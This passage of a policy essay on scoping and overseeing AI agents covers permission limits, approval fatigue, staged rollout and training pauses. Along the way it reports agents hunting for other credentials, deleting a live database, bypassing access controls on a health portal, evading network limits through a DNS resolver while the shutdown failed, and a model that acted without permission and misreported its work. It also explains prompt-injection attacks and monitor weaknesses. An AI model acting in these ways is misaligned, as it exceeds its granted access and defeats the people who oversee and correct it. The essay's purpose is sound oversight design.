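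A quota would also have a drawback. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. But an allowance of 10,000 conversations a year might be plenty for a village campaign against a bypass and still stop a national party from contacting every voter. Even with equal quotas, AI developers could still decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

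### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Both reasons for keeping a use rare apply in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A mistake by such a weapon can kill someone, and surveillance on that scale was once too expensive to attempt.

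President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March 2026 by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk and telling all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives these details and calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

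The department's main argument is that it can't depend on a supplier that forbids what an army does. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, on CNBC on 20 November: "Well, who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" Michael described Anthropic's terms as ruling out weapons development and battlefield management in general, much broader than the two limits Axios reports.

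Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for publicly voicing its concerns. Seventeen former national security officials have since supported its case, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They say the department announced its decision before giving reasons, and that developers can't keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes can get them banned. They add that the ban could deprive the government of Mythos, in which the Pentagon is still interested.

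Anthropic won one case and lost another because the government had used two different laws. In August, the California court ruled that the first designation was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

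Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had evidence that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The government feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable. It also held that the law can apply to a supplier that has no bad intentions, a reading the dissenting judge rejected.

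On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). Michael says the Pentagon isn't using Claude for "war activities".

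Neither court had to decide whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons are acceptable. On surveillance, a promise to stay within the law offers less protection than it seems to, since some tracking is legal only because it was once too expensive to need a law against it. On weapons, the department has a better case that an elected government should decide what its army may use. A commander also needs to know before an operation starts what the software will refuse to do.

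A contract could address that worry by listing the excluded uses and requiring tests of the model on the permitted ones and notice of any change. If the department couldn't accept the exclusions, it could buy from another company without banning its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Congress could also write the two limits into law, so they would apply whichever company's model the department used.

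## Setting what an agent may touch

Once an institution has permitted a use, it still has to set the agent's scope, meaning what the agent can reach and what it may do there. Suppose a secondary school wants an agent to reorder paper, glue and printer ink. The use is harmless enough, but an agent with the business manager's login could also read 1,100 pupils' records, email their parents and empty the school's bank account. The school can set a narrower scope in six steps:

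1. List everything the agent could reach.
2. Split what it could do there into reading, drafting, changing, sending, paying, deleting and delegating.
3. Grant only the actions the task needs, and set a date when the permission ends.
4. Have the systems the agent touches enforce the limits.
5. Calculate the maximum loss, and remove permissions until the school could bear it.
6. Add an approval step before any remaining action that needs a person's judgement.

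### What it could reach and do

The list should cover files, accounts, money, messages, networks and other agents, including those nobody intends the agent to use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose login failed partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, it began searching the computer for other credentials. So if the school keeps a bank password in a shared folder, the list should include the bank account.

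Other agents belong there too. If the school's agent asks a supplier's agent for a quote, the school controls what its own agent sends but not what happens to the information afterwards. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that some failures arise in interactions between different organisations' agents, which no single organisation can control.

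The school then decides on each kind of action separately.

| Action | Example | Can the school undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up the price of paper | Not if private information leaks | The catalogue |
| Draft | Prepare an order | Yes | Any order |
| Change | Add a supplier or edit its bank details | Only if someone notices before the next payment | None |
| Send | Email a supplier | No | None, apart from the order itself |
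| Pay | Buy 40 reams of paper | Sometimes, by returning the goods | Up to £200 an order and £2,000 a day, to existing suppliers |
| Delete | Remove old invoices | Only from a backup | None |
| Delegate | Have another agent find a cheaper supplier | Not once that agent has acted | None |

Letting an agent read data can do permanent harm even though reading changes nothing, because nobody can take back a pupil's medical history once it has leaked. Deleting is risky partly because people give vague instructions. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, even though it could have been someone else's.

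Permissions should also expire. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving agents short-lived credentials, each tied to one task and one system. If the credential for an order lasts an hour, a thief who steals it on Friday evening can't use it on Saturday. The school also needs to be able to cancel credentials, because stopping the agent doesn't invalidate those it has already passed to another service.

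### Put the limits outside the agent

If the school's payment system rejects any order above £200, the limit holds even when the agent misunderstands or ignores its instructions. An instruction from the business manager never to spend more than £200 is less reliable. Yan (2026) reports in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that the Meta researcher whose agent deleted her emails had told it to "confirm before acting".

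Written instructions are still common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 14 let users write rules for the agent. These systems tend to accept rules in ordinary language and leave the agent to interpret them. Wang and colleagues call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

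Limits set elsewhere can still be too loose. Wang and colleagues cite an incident in July 2025 in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during development work. The agent's settings had allowed it to write to live systems, which the task didn't require. They also found that an agent's permissions tend to widen with use, because people click "always allow" to dismiss a prompt and nothing later narrows the permissions. If permissions expired, someone would at least have to reconsider them.

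A spending limit also doesn't stop an agent from making a commitment that falls within it. OpenAI imagines an agent that is processing invoices when it notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription so that the invoices can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked it to do. The school's payment system should therefore reject recurring payments from the agent, whatever the amount.

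When the system rejects an order, the agent should leave the business manager a draft of the order and the reason it was rejected. If orders fail without explanation, somebody will eventually give the agent the manager's login so that supplies arrive on time.

### What the school could lose

The agent can spend at most £2,000 a day, but the maximum loss also depends on how long a fault can continue before someone stops it. Suppose the business manager checks payments at 9am on weekdays. After Friday's check, the agent could spend £2,000 that day, £2,000 on each day of the weekend and £2,000 before Monday's check, or £8,000 in total. If the payment system accepts the agent's orders only between 9am and 5pm on school days, the agent can spend at most £2,000 between two checks.

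The school would probably recover some of that £2,000 by returning unopened boxes to suppliers it knows. The maximum loss should still include the full £2,000, since a supplier might refuse.

If the school lets the agent add suppliers, the maximum is still £2,000, but all of it could go to a thief's account and be unrecoverable by morning.

Letting the agent change suppliers' bank details is much worse. The school's finance office pays suppliers £60,000 on the last day of each month, separately from the agent's orders. If the agent replaces every supplier's account number the day before, the finance office will send the whole £60,000 to the wrong accounts. With the agent's own £2,000, the maximum loss rises to £62,000. The school might easily grant this permission without noticing the added risk, because the agent still can't make a payment above £200 and editing a bank record looks like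 clerical work.

The agent can still draft the change. A member of staff would then phone the supplier, on the number already in the school's records, before anyone saves it. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The phone call adds such a decision, which brings the maximum back to £2,000.

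Whether £2,000 is acceptable depends on the school. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* and propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an agent's authority should match the checks and containment around it. On that view, £2,000 is reasonable for a school that checks payments every morning but too much for one where nobody looks at the accounts until July.

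### Why combinations matter

Two permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as in the case of the bank details. Access to private records and the ability to send messages are another such pair. If the agent also reads text written by strangers, an outsider can use that text to exploit both permissions.

Language models can't reliably separate the text they are working on from the instructions they are supposed to follow. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in an email or a web page that the agent will read. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that until developers can reliably detect these attacks, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session:

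- A: it processes material from sources nobody has reason to trust.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta illustrates the rule with an agent that manages an inbox. A spam email could instruct it to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the agent reads the spam, can open the private messages and can send email. The developer can prevent it by removing any one of these abilities, for example by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders. Alternatively, the user can approve each message before it is sent. An agent may also switch from one permitted pair of abilities to another during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private files, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens them.

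The school's purchasing agent seems to have all three properties. It reads catalogue descriptions written by suppliers, has access to the sensitive payment system, and makes purchases, which have effects outside the system. Taken literally, the rule would require the business manager to approve every purchase, even a bottle of glue.

Meta intends the rule to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, but it doesn't distinguish between an account that can pay £200 to a known stationer and one that can pay £60,000 to anybody. If a dishonest supplier hid instructions in its product descriptions, the worst result would be £2,000 of unwanted stationery from a company the school could identify. A low maximum loss seems a reasonable substitute for approval here, but not if the agent could also read pupils' records and email suppliers, because no spending limit makes a leak less harmful.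 The school should then use two agents, so that neither can both read the records and email suppliers.

Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted material can still delete a live database.

The number of tool combinations also grows quickly. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs, which someone could check in an afternoon, while one with 40 tools has 780. Updates make checking harder, because a connection that only reads data today may later gain the ability to write. OpenAI recommends blocking any new function until whoever is responsible for the connection has reviewed it. Removing tools that the agent rarely uses is probably the easiest precaution, and going from 40 tools to 20 eliminates 590 of the 780 pairs.

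### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy by how far it is designed to operate without its user, and they distinguish five roles the user can have. At the school, the roles might look like this.

| User's role | How the work is divided | Example at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps when asked | Choosing a new catering company |
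| Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over | Working out a year's science supplies |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views | Replacing 30 chairs |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck or before important actions | Buying a £600 printer |
| Observer | The user can watch, and can switch the agent off | Reordering paper |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak agent work alone on a simple, well-defined task. Mitchell and colleagues use a different scale, which ranks agents by how much of the program the model controls.

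The five levels describe whole agents, but the school's staff need to take all five roles with one agent. Feng and colleagues illustrate every level with the same model, tools and request, so this seems technically possible. The business manager should choose her role for each action, because a single setting would either make her approve orders for paper or let the agent choose a caterer while she only watched.

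The proposed way of measuring autonomy is less convincing. Testers would first run the agent alone, then add help until it completed enough of its tasks, and the least help it needed would determine its level. But this measures how much help the agent needs to finish a job, and an agent that can pay suppliers without help can probably also pay the wrong one.

Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop approvers from agreeing to everything without thinking. Two sets of results from August 2026 suggest that this is a serious problem.

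### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Yan tested whether people are better protected if they set rules for an agent in advance. The 113 participants, US residents who didn't work in the software industry, each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of emails and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary to do what the user had requested, and the other seven went beyond the request, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

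One group had to approve or refuse every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, for sending or publishing information, for deleting things and for accessing private information.

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions that went ahead | Average time spent |
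|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the user on what it referred | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 60% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, although they felt as much in control as the others. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only their difference from the group that decided on everything was statistically reliable. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

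Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The clearest example is access to private information, where 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Neither of the two actions in that category was necessary, so "never" would have blocked both without interfering with anything the user wanted.

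Some of these approvals were sensible. The agent asked 31 people whether it could call the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them agreed, which seems harmless. But when the agent asked to do something that the participant had said, before the day began, it should never do, the participant approved in 24 of 56 cases.

The study lasted about 11 minutes and used no real money or messages, so people may have been less careful than usual. Yan later added 19 people to the rule-writing group without random assignment, but the result was similar with only the original 16. The study doesn't show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have assumed their rules had already dealt with anything dangerous.

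### How often people say yes

Programmers who use agents at work approve an even higher share of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. An earlier company post put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

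An experiment described in the same post is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

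In auto mode, a model checks each action instead of the user, and Anthropic published these results to support making that mode the default for most of its customers. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Even if programmers are three times as careful with their own code, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Adding a tired person to review what the check let through would therefore have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

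An 89% success rate isn't high enough to rely on alone, because an agent that attempts ten dangerous actions will probably get at least one through. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the check missed 17%. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

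### Where an approval step helps

People consider some of an agent's questions more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Plans may be wrong more often, but a user can also judge whether a plan describes the work she wanted, while a request to run a particular command may mean little to her.

An approval step therefore works best when requests are rare and the person has information the software lacks. If all 60 of the school agent's weekly orders needed approval, the business manager would soon approve them without reading them. With the £200 allowance, about three might need approval, and she would know whether the school needs, say, 30 chairs. Each request should show her the supplier, the total price and whether the school can return the goods. Software should check that the 16-digit order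 number matches the invoice.

Everything else should be allowed or forbidden in advance. Small orders go through, because the school can bear the maximum loss. The agent never reads pupils' records, because it doesn't need them to buy glue. In Yan's study, "ask" let most of the unrequested actions through, even though it seems like a cautious compromise between allowing and forbidding.

Yan suggests two ways to reduce the number of requests further. If a user keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a permanent rule for that recipient alone. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel before the agent goes ahead. A countdown would suit moving a meeting but not deleting the only copy of a file, since the user may be away and miss it.

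### How scope failed in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The site refused to give the agent some information, and the agent found a way around the restriction.

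The damage was small. OpenAI told Information Age, in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. This was because the site held no patient records, not because of any limit on the agent. The agent needed only published figures to answer questions about public spending, but it could also try to bypass restrictions on other people's systems.

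Listing every website a research agent may visit would be impractical. A developer could instead allow only ordinary requests for public pages and have separate software end the attempt when a site refuses access. The agent would fail to answer some questions, but leaving other people's systems alone is worth that small loss.

Nobody stopped the agent at the time. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September in a message to a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The maximum loss for an agent that can reach other organisations' systems therefore has to cover weeks or months of undetected activity.

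Tests have reached real organisations too, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a brief Ukrainian-language report that doesn't explain how. A test of an agent's ability to attack computers should run on a network that isn't connected to anyone else's. Otherwise the agent's scope includes those other networks, even if the testers have told it to attack only practice targets.

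## Keeping limits effective as use grows

A limit that works for one school can fail when thousands of schools use the same agent. The purchasing agent places about 12 orders a day for its school. Suppose a buying service tries it in 17 schools, where it places about 200 orders a day. If it gets 0.5% of them wrong, for example by ordering the wrong size of paper, that is one wrong order a day. A reviewer who can check 300 orders a day can read them all and still have time to phone the supplier.

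If 1,700 schools then join, the agent places 20,000 orders a day and gets 100 wrong. Checking every order would take 67 reviewers. A service that keeps its one reviewer can still say that a person checks the agent's work, but that reviewer will see fewer than one order in 60.

The error rate would have to fall to 0.005%, or one in 20,000, to keep wrong orders to one a day. It would be hard to show in a pilot that an agent is this reliable. If the agent made no mistakes in 60,000 orders, the service could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 0.005%, but at 200 orders a day, the pilot would take 300 days.

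Alternatively, the service can reduce the number of orders that can do lasting harm. Suppose 99% of orders are small repeat purchases from suppliers who collect wrong orders and refund them in full. Then only 200 orders a day can do lasting harm, about one of those is wrong, and one reviewer can read all 200. The service can achieve this by negotiating better return terms, even if the agent never improves.

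### When every copy makes the same mistake

A returns desk that handles 150 orders a day could keep up with a hundred wrong orders a day if they came steadily. But the errors may come all at once, because all the copies run on one model and read the same catalogues. If a large supplier starts listing glue by the box of 12 instead of by the bottle, every copy may miss the change on the same morning.

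Suppose the agent gets only 50 orders wrong on an ordinary day, but one day in 200 a shared mistake spoils half of all orders, or 10,000. The average is still about 100 wrong orders a day, but the returns desk needs about 100 working days to clear the errors from the bad day. The supplier may also run out of glue, leaving none for schools that ordered correctly by hand.

The pilot would probably give no warning of this. A 60-day pilot has a 74% chance of missing such a day. If it did include one, there would be 100 wrong orders, which one person could sort out by the end of the week.

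Giving each new version of the agent to a tenth of the schools first would limit the damage from a faulty update. It wouldn't help with the glue, because old and new versions read the same catalogue. A second model checking the orders might misread the catalogue too, so the most dependable protection is probably a simple rule in the payment system that rejects any order for more than five times a school's usual quantity.

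### What happened to review when output doubled

Software companies keep good records of who checked what, so they offer the best evidence on whether human review keeps up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they join the main program.

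The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI may not account for all of this increase, because developers chose when to adopt it and output was rising across the company. The study's main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

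The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

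The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than the percentage did, because the total also grew. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, about 110 had no human review. The same company now produces 3,100, and about 990 of them are not reviewed by a human, nine times as many as before.

Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers reversed didn't rise, which suggests that AI reviewers made up for some of the lost human attention, or that human review had caught less than people assumed. But as He and colleagues point out, this measure misses defects and code that has become hard to maintain, since developers don't reverse changes over flaws they haven't noticed.

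Open-source AI projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. These contributors' work therefore already received less review than other people's before agents were in use.

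Review may also disappear where a project needs it most. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Projects approved these pull requests faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. When people worked without AI, core members got the faster approval and lighter scrutiny.

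Software can monitor a growing number of actions more easily than people can. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that monitors its models' tool use and adds an estimated 20% to the computing it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If that share stays the same, monitoring will grow with use. But people still must handle the alerts, and Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they expect.

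The buying service should therefore limit how many orders reach each reviewer. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer has 96 seconds per order if she gets 300 orders, and 48 if she gets 600. If 300 orders are waiting, the agent should save further ones as drafts. The service can also plant a few wrong orders each week, with the payment system set to block them, and count how many she catches. If she misses most of them, the approval step adds delay without much protection.

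### Why a budget in pounds stops working

The service might try to limit the agent by capping its spending on computing. At 5p per order, a daily budget of £50 allows 1,000 orders. If the price falls tenfold, the same budget allows 10,000, without anyone having decided to raise the limit. Gundlach and co-authors estimated in November 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, the tenfold fall would take 12 to 17 months.

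In August 2026, Zhu reported a contrary finding about the price of a completed task. Both findings could be right, because a newer agent may use much more computing on each task, for example by trying several approaches and checking the results. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Output per developer meanwhile rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Some of that increase came from larger pull requests and the lack of a spending limit, rather than from a higher price for the same work.

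If the price per order rose to 50p, the £50 budget would run out after 100 orders, and the service would probably raise the budget to keep the schools supplied. When the price later fell, the bigger budget would remain. Tying the budget to a price index could prevent this only if the service knew which price to follow.

Lawmakers have a similar problem with limits based on computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that developers can also make a model more capable after training, by letting it work longer on each answer or giving it tools. A capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training calculations might then need only 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Ansari still considers the threshold useful for a first screening.

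The buying service should cap the quantities that determine the damage, and count them across all the schools together. A cap on total actions, such as 60,000 purchased items a day, stays effective no matter how much computing costs. The cap should count items rather than orders, because an agent could otherwise put forty purchases into one order.

The total value at risk also needs a cap, because the schools' separate limits add up. Each school can lose at most £2,000 between checks, but 1,700 schools could lose £3.4 million if one dishonest supplier fooled every copy of the agent. If the schools together normally spend £600,000 a day, a joint cap of £900,000 leaves room for busy days and cuts the largest possible loss by nearly three quarters. This cap is also in pounds, but cheaper computing doesn't weaken it because it limits the loss directly.

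Neither cap would stop an agent from cancelling a £400 lunch delivery by mistake, because that is a single action of modest value. But 200 children would go without lunch, so the service should also cap how many people the agents' actions can affect in a day without somebody's approval.

### Expanding in stages

The service can avoid a 300-day pilot by growing in steps. In the conditions below, a "costly mistake" is a wrong order that the reviewer misses and the school can't reverse for free.

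| Stage | Schools | Orders a day | Condition for entering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 17 | 200 | The payment system enforces every limit, and someone has tested the off switch |
| Second stage | 170 | 2,000 | No costly mistake in 6,000 orders |
| Full use | 1,700 | 20,000 | No costly mistake in 60,000 orders |

Each of the last two conditions takes 30 days to meet at the stage before. Meeting it gives the service about 95% confidence that the next stage will average no more than one costly mistake a day. An agent that only just reaches that standard will usually fail the trial, so the service may prefer a longer trial that allows a few mistakes. The service should also test the agent on a deliberately faulty catalogue, because a shared mistake that happens once in 200 days probably won't appear in a 30-day trial.

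The service needs to set these conditions before the pilot starts. By the end, staff will have spent months preparing for the next stage, and someone will suggest that a serious mistake was minor.

OpenAI also now works in stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three, with a safety review required to advance. Models first run in closed research environments, then do practical work for employees, and finally reach the public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, adds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. Several senior managers should review the documentation, each with a veto, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Reviewers can consider dangers that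 a count of mistakes would not reveal, but a company under commercial pressure can also persuade itself to reach a favourable conclusion.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes these reasons from a Wall Street Journal interview with the company's head of safety systems.

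An institution should be able to tighten limits faster than it loosens them. Suppose a second reviewer at the buying service checks 300 randomly chosen orders a day. At the usual error rate of 0.5%, she finds one or two that are wrong. If she finds six or more, the system automatically restricts the agent to drafting. At the usual error rate, that would happen by chance about once in 220 working days, which is rare enough to tolerate. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the system would almost certainly restrict the agent on the first day. A rise to 1% would trigger the restriction only about one day in twelve, so someone should also check the monthly totals.

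### How OpenAI's September pause ended

A trigger also needs a working way to stop the agent. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. While being tested on searching for information, the agent found that the network restrictions still let it reach a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical addresses of websites. It passed its queries through the resolver.

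Under rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. This time the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed and the agent ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

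OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and running them internally, so they could no longer use tools for any internal work. Kahn reports that before resuming training, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and make further attempts to break its own defences.

OpenAI had teams of agents make those attempts. The agents escaped their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the faults, improved its shutdown systems and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Training now takes place without live internet access, so the agents'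 scope is still narrower than it was before the pause.

The pause was useful because OpenAI spent it attacking its own systems and found faults that closing the original gap would not have fixed. However, OpenAI both set the conditions and decided when it had met them. It didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

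This was also OpenAI's second pause in three months. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face and lasted two weeks, and the controls introduced after it didn't prevent the September escape. An institution that resumes after a pause should therefore spend some time at an earlier stage before returning to full use.

杨 reports that OpenAI has since proposed pausing training automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That would help if staff were asleep or reluctant to interrupt an expensive run. It might not have helped on 20 September, when the automatic shutdown failed. The buying service should use its off switch on an ordinary working day every month and check whether any orders still go out.

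### Permissions that pile up and agents nobody can remove

Expiry dates keep an agent's permissions from piling up, but the work of renewing them grows with use. If 1,700 schools each renew ten permissions twice a year, someone has to make 34,000 decisions, or about 136 every working day, and will soon approve them all without reading them.

Instead, the service can decide centrally on the ten types of permission and use its records to remove from each school any permission it hasn't used for six months. When a permission expires, the agent should still be able to draft, so that a forgotten renewal doesn't leave a school without paper.

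After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut permissions more drastically. It stopped its most advanced models in research systems from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with possible internet access, and assessed each job before letting it resume. It also reduced systems' permanent privileges. Help Net Security reports that meeting the new standards caused significant costs and delays, and that many jobs were still on hold in August. Regular expiry dates for permissions would spread out the assessments and might avoid the need to stop all such work at once.

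OpenAI could stop its agents because the work was internal and the company bore much of the cost itself. Stopping is harder once other people depend on an agent. In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat warns that switching costs rise quickly when agents become embedded in technical systems, business models and users' expectations. Competition also gives deployers a reason to keep increasing their agents' autonomy.

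Suppose a fault in the purchasing agent costs each school £10 a month. During the pilot, business managers still remember how to order supplies, and going back to the old method costs £50 per school, so withdrawing the agent pays for itself in five months. Three years later, the managers have other duties, the supplier has closed its telephone line, and going back costs £500 per school. Withdrawing the agent would now take 50 months to pay for itself, so the service puts up with the fault.

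To keep the agent easy to withdraw, the service could have a tenth of the schools switch it off for a week each term and order by hand. If that takes each school three hours, it would use 510 hours of staff time a term at full scale. The service should count how many essential deliveries arrive on time and stop adding schools if too many don't. A month's stock of paper and soap would also give each school time to find another way of ordering.

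A benefits office can't stockpile decisions in advance, so if it has to switch off an agent that assesses claims, it could continue paying existing claimants last month's amount while staff handle new claims, starting with those from people who have no other income. The office should find out how many claims its staff can still assess in a week before it lets the agent take over the rest of the assessments.

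## Who can impose a limit, and what happens when others do not

A benefits office can switch off an agent it runs itself, but not the agents that claimants use. It can refuse the claims those agents send, ask the developers to change them, or wait for a law. In each case, the people who must act know only part of what is going on.

Suppose a diner's agent books ten tables for Saturday. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see all ten bookings and could make the agent stop at one. But it can't tell whether the diner is greedy or is finding tables for ten groups of wedding guests. Each restaurant could demand a deposit, but it sees only its own booking, which looks like any other. The government could ban multiple bookings, but it would hear about an empty table only if someone complained.

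| Party | What it can enforce | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
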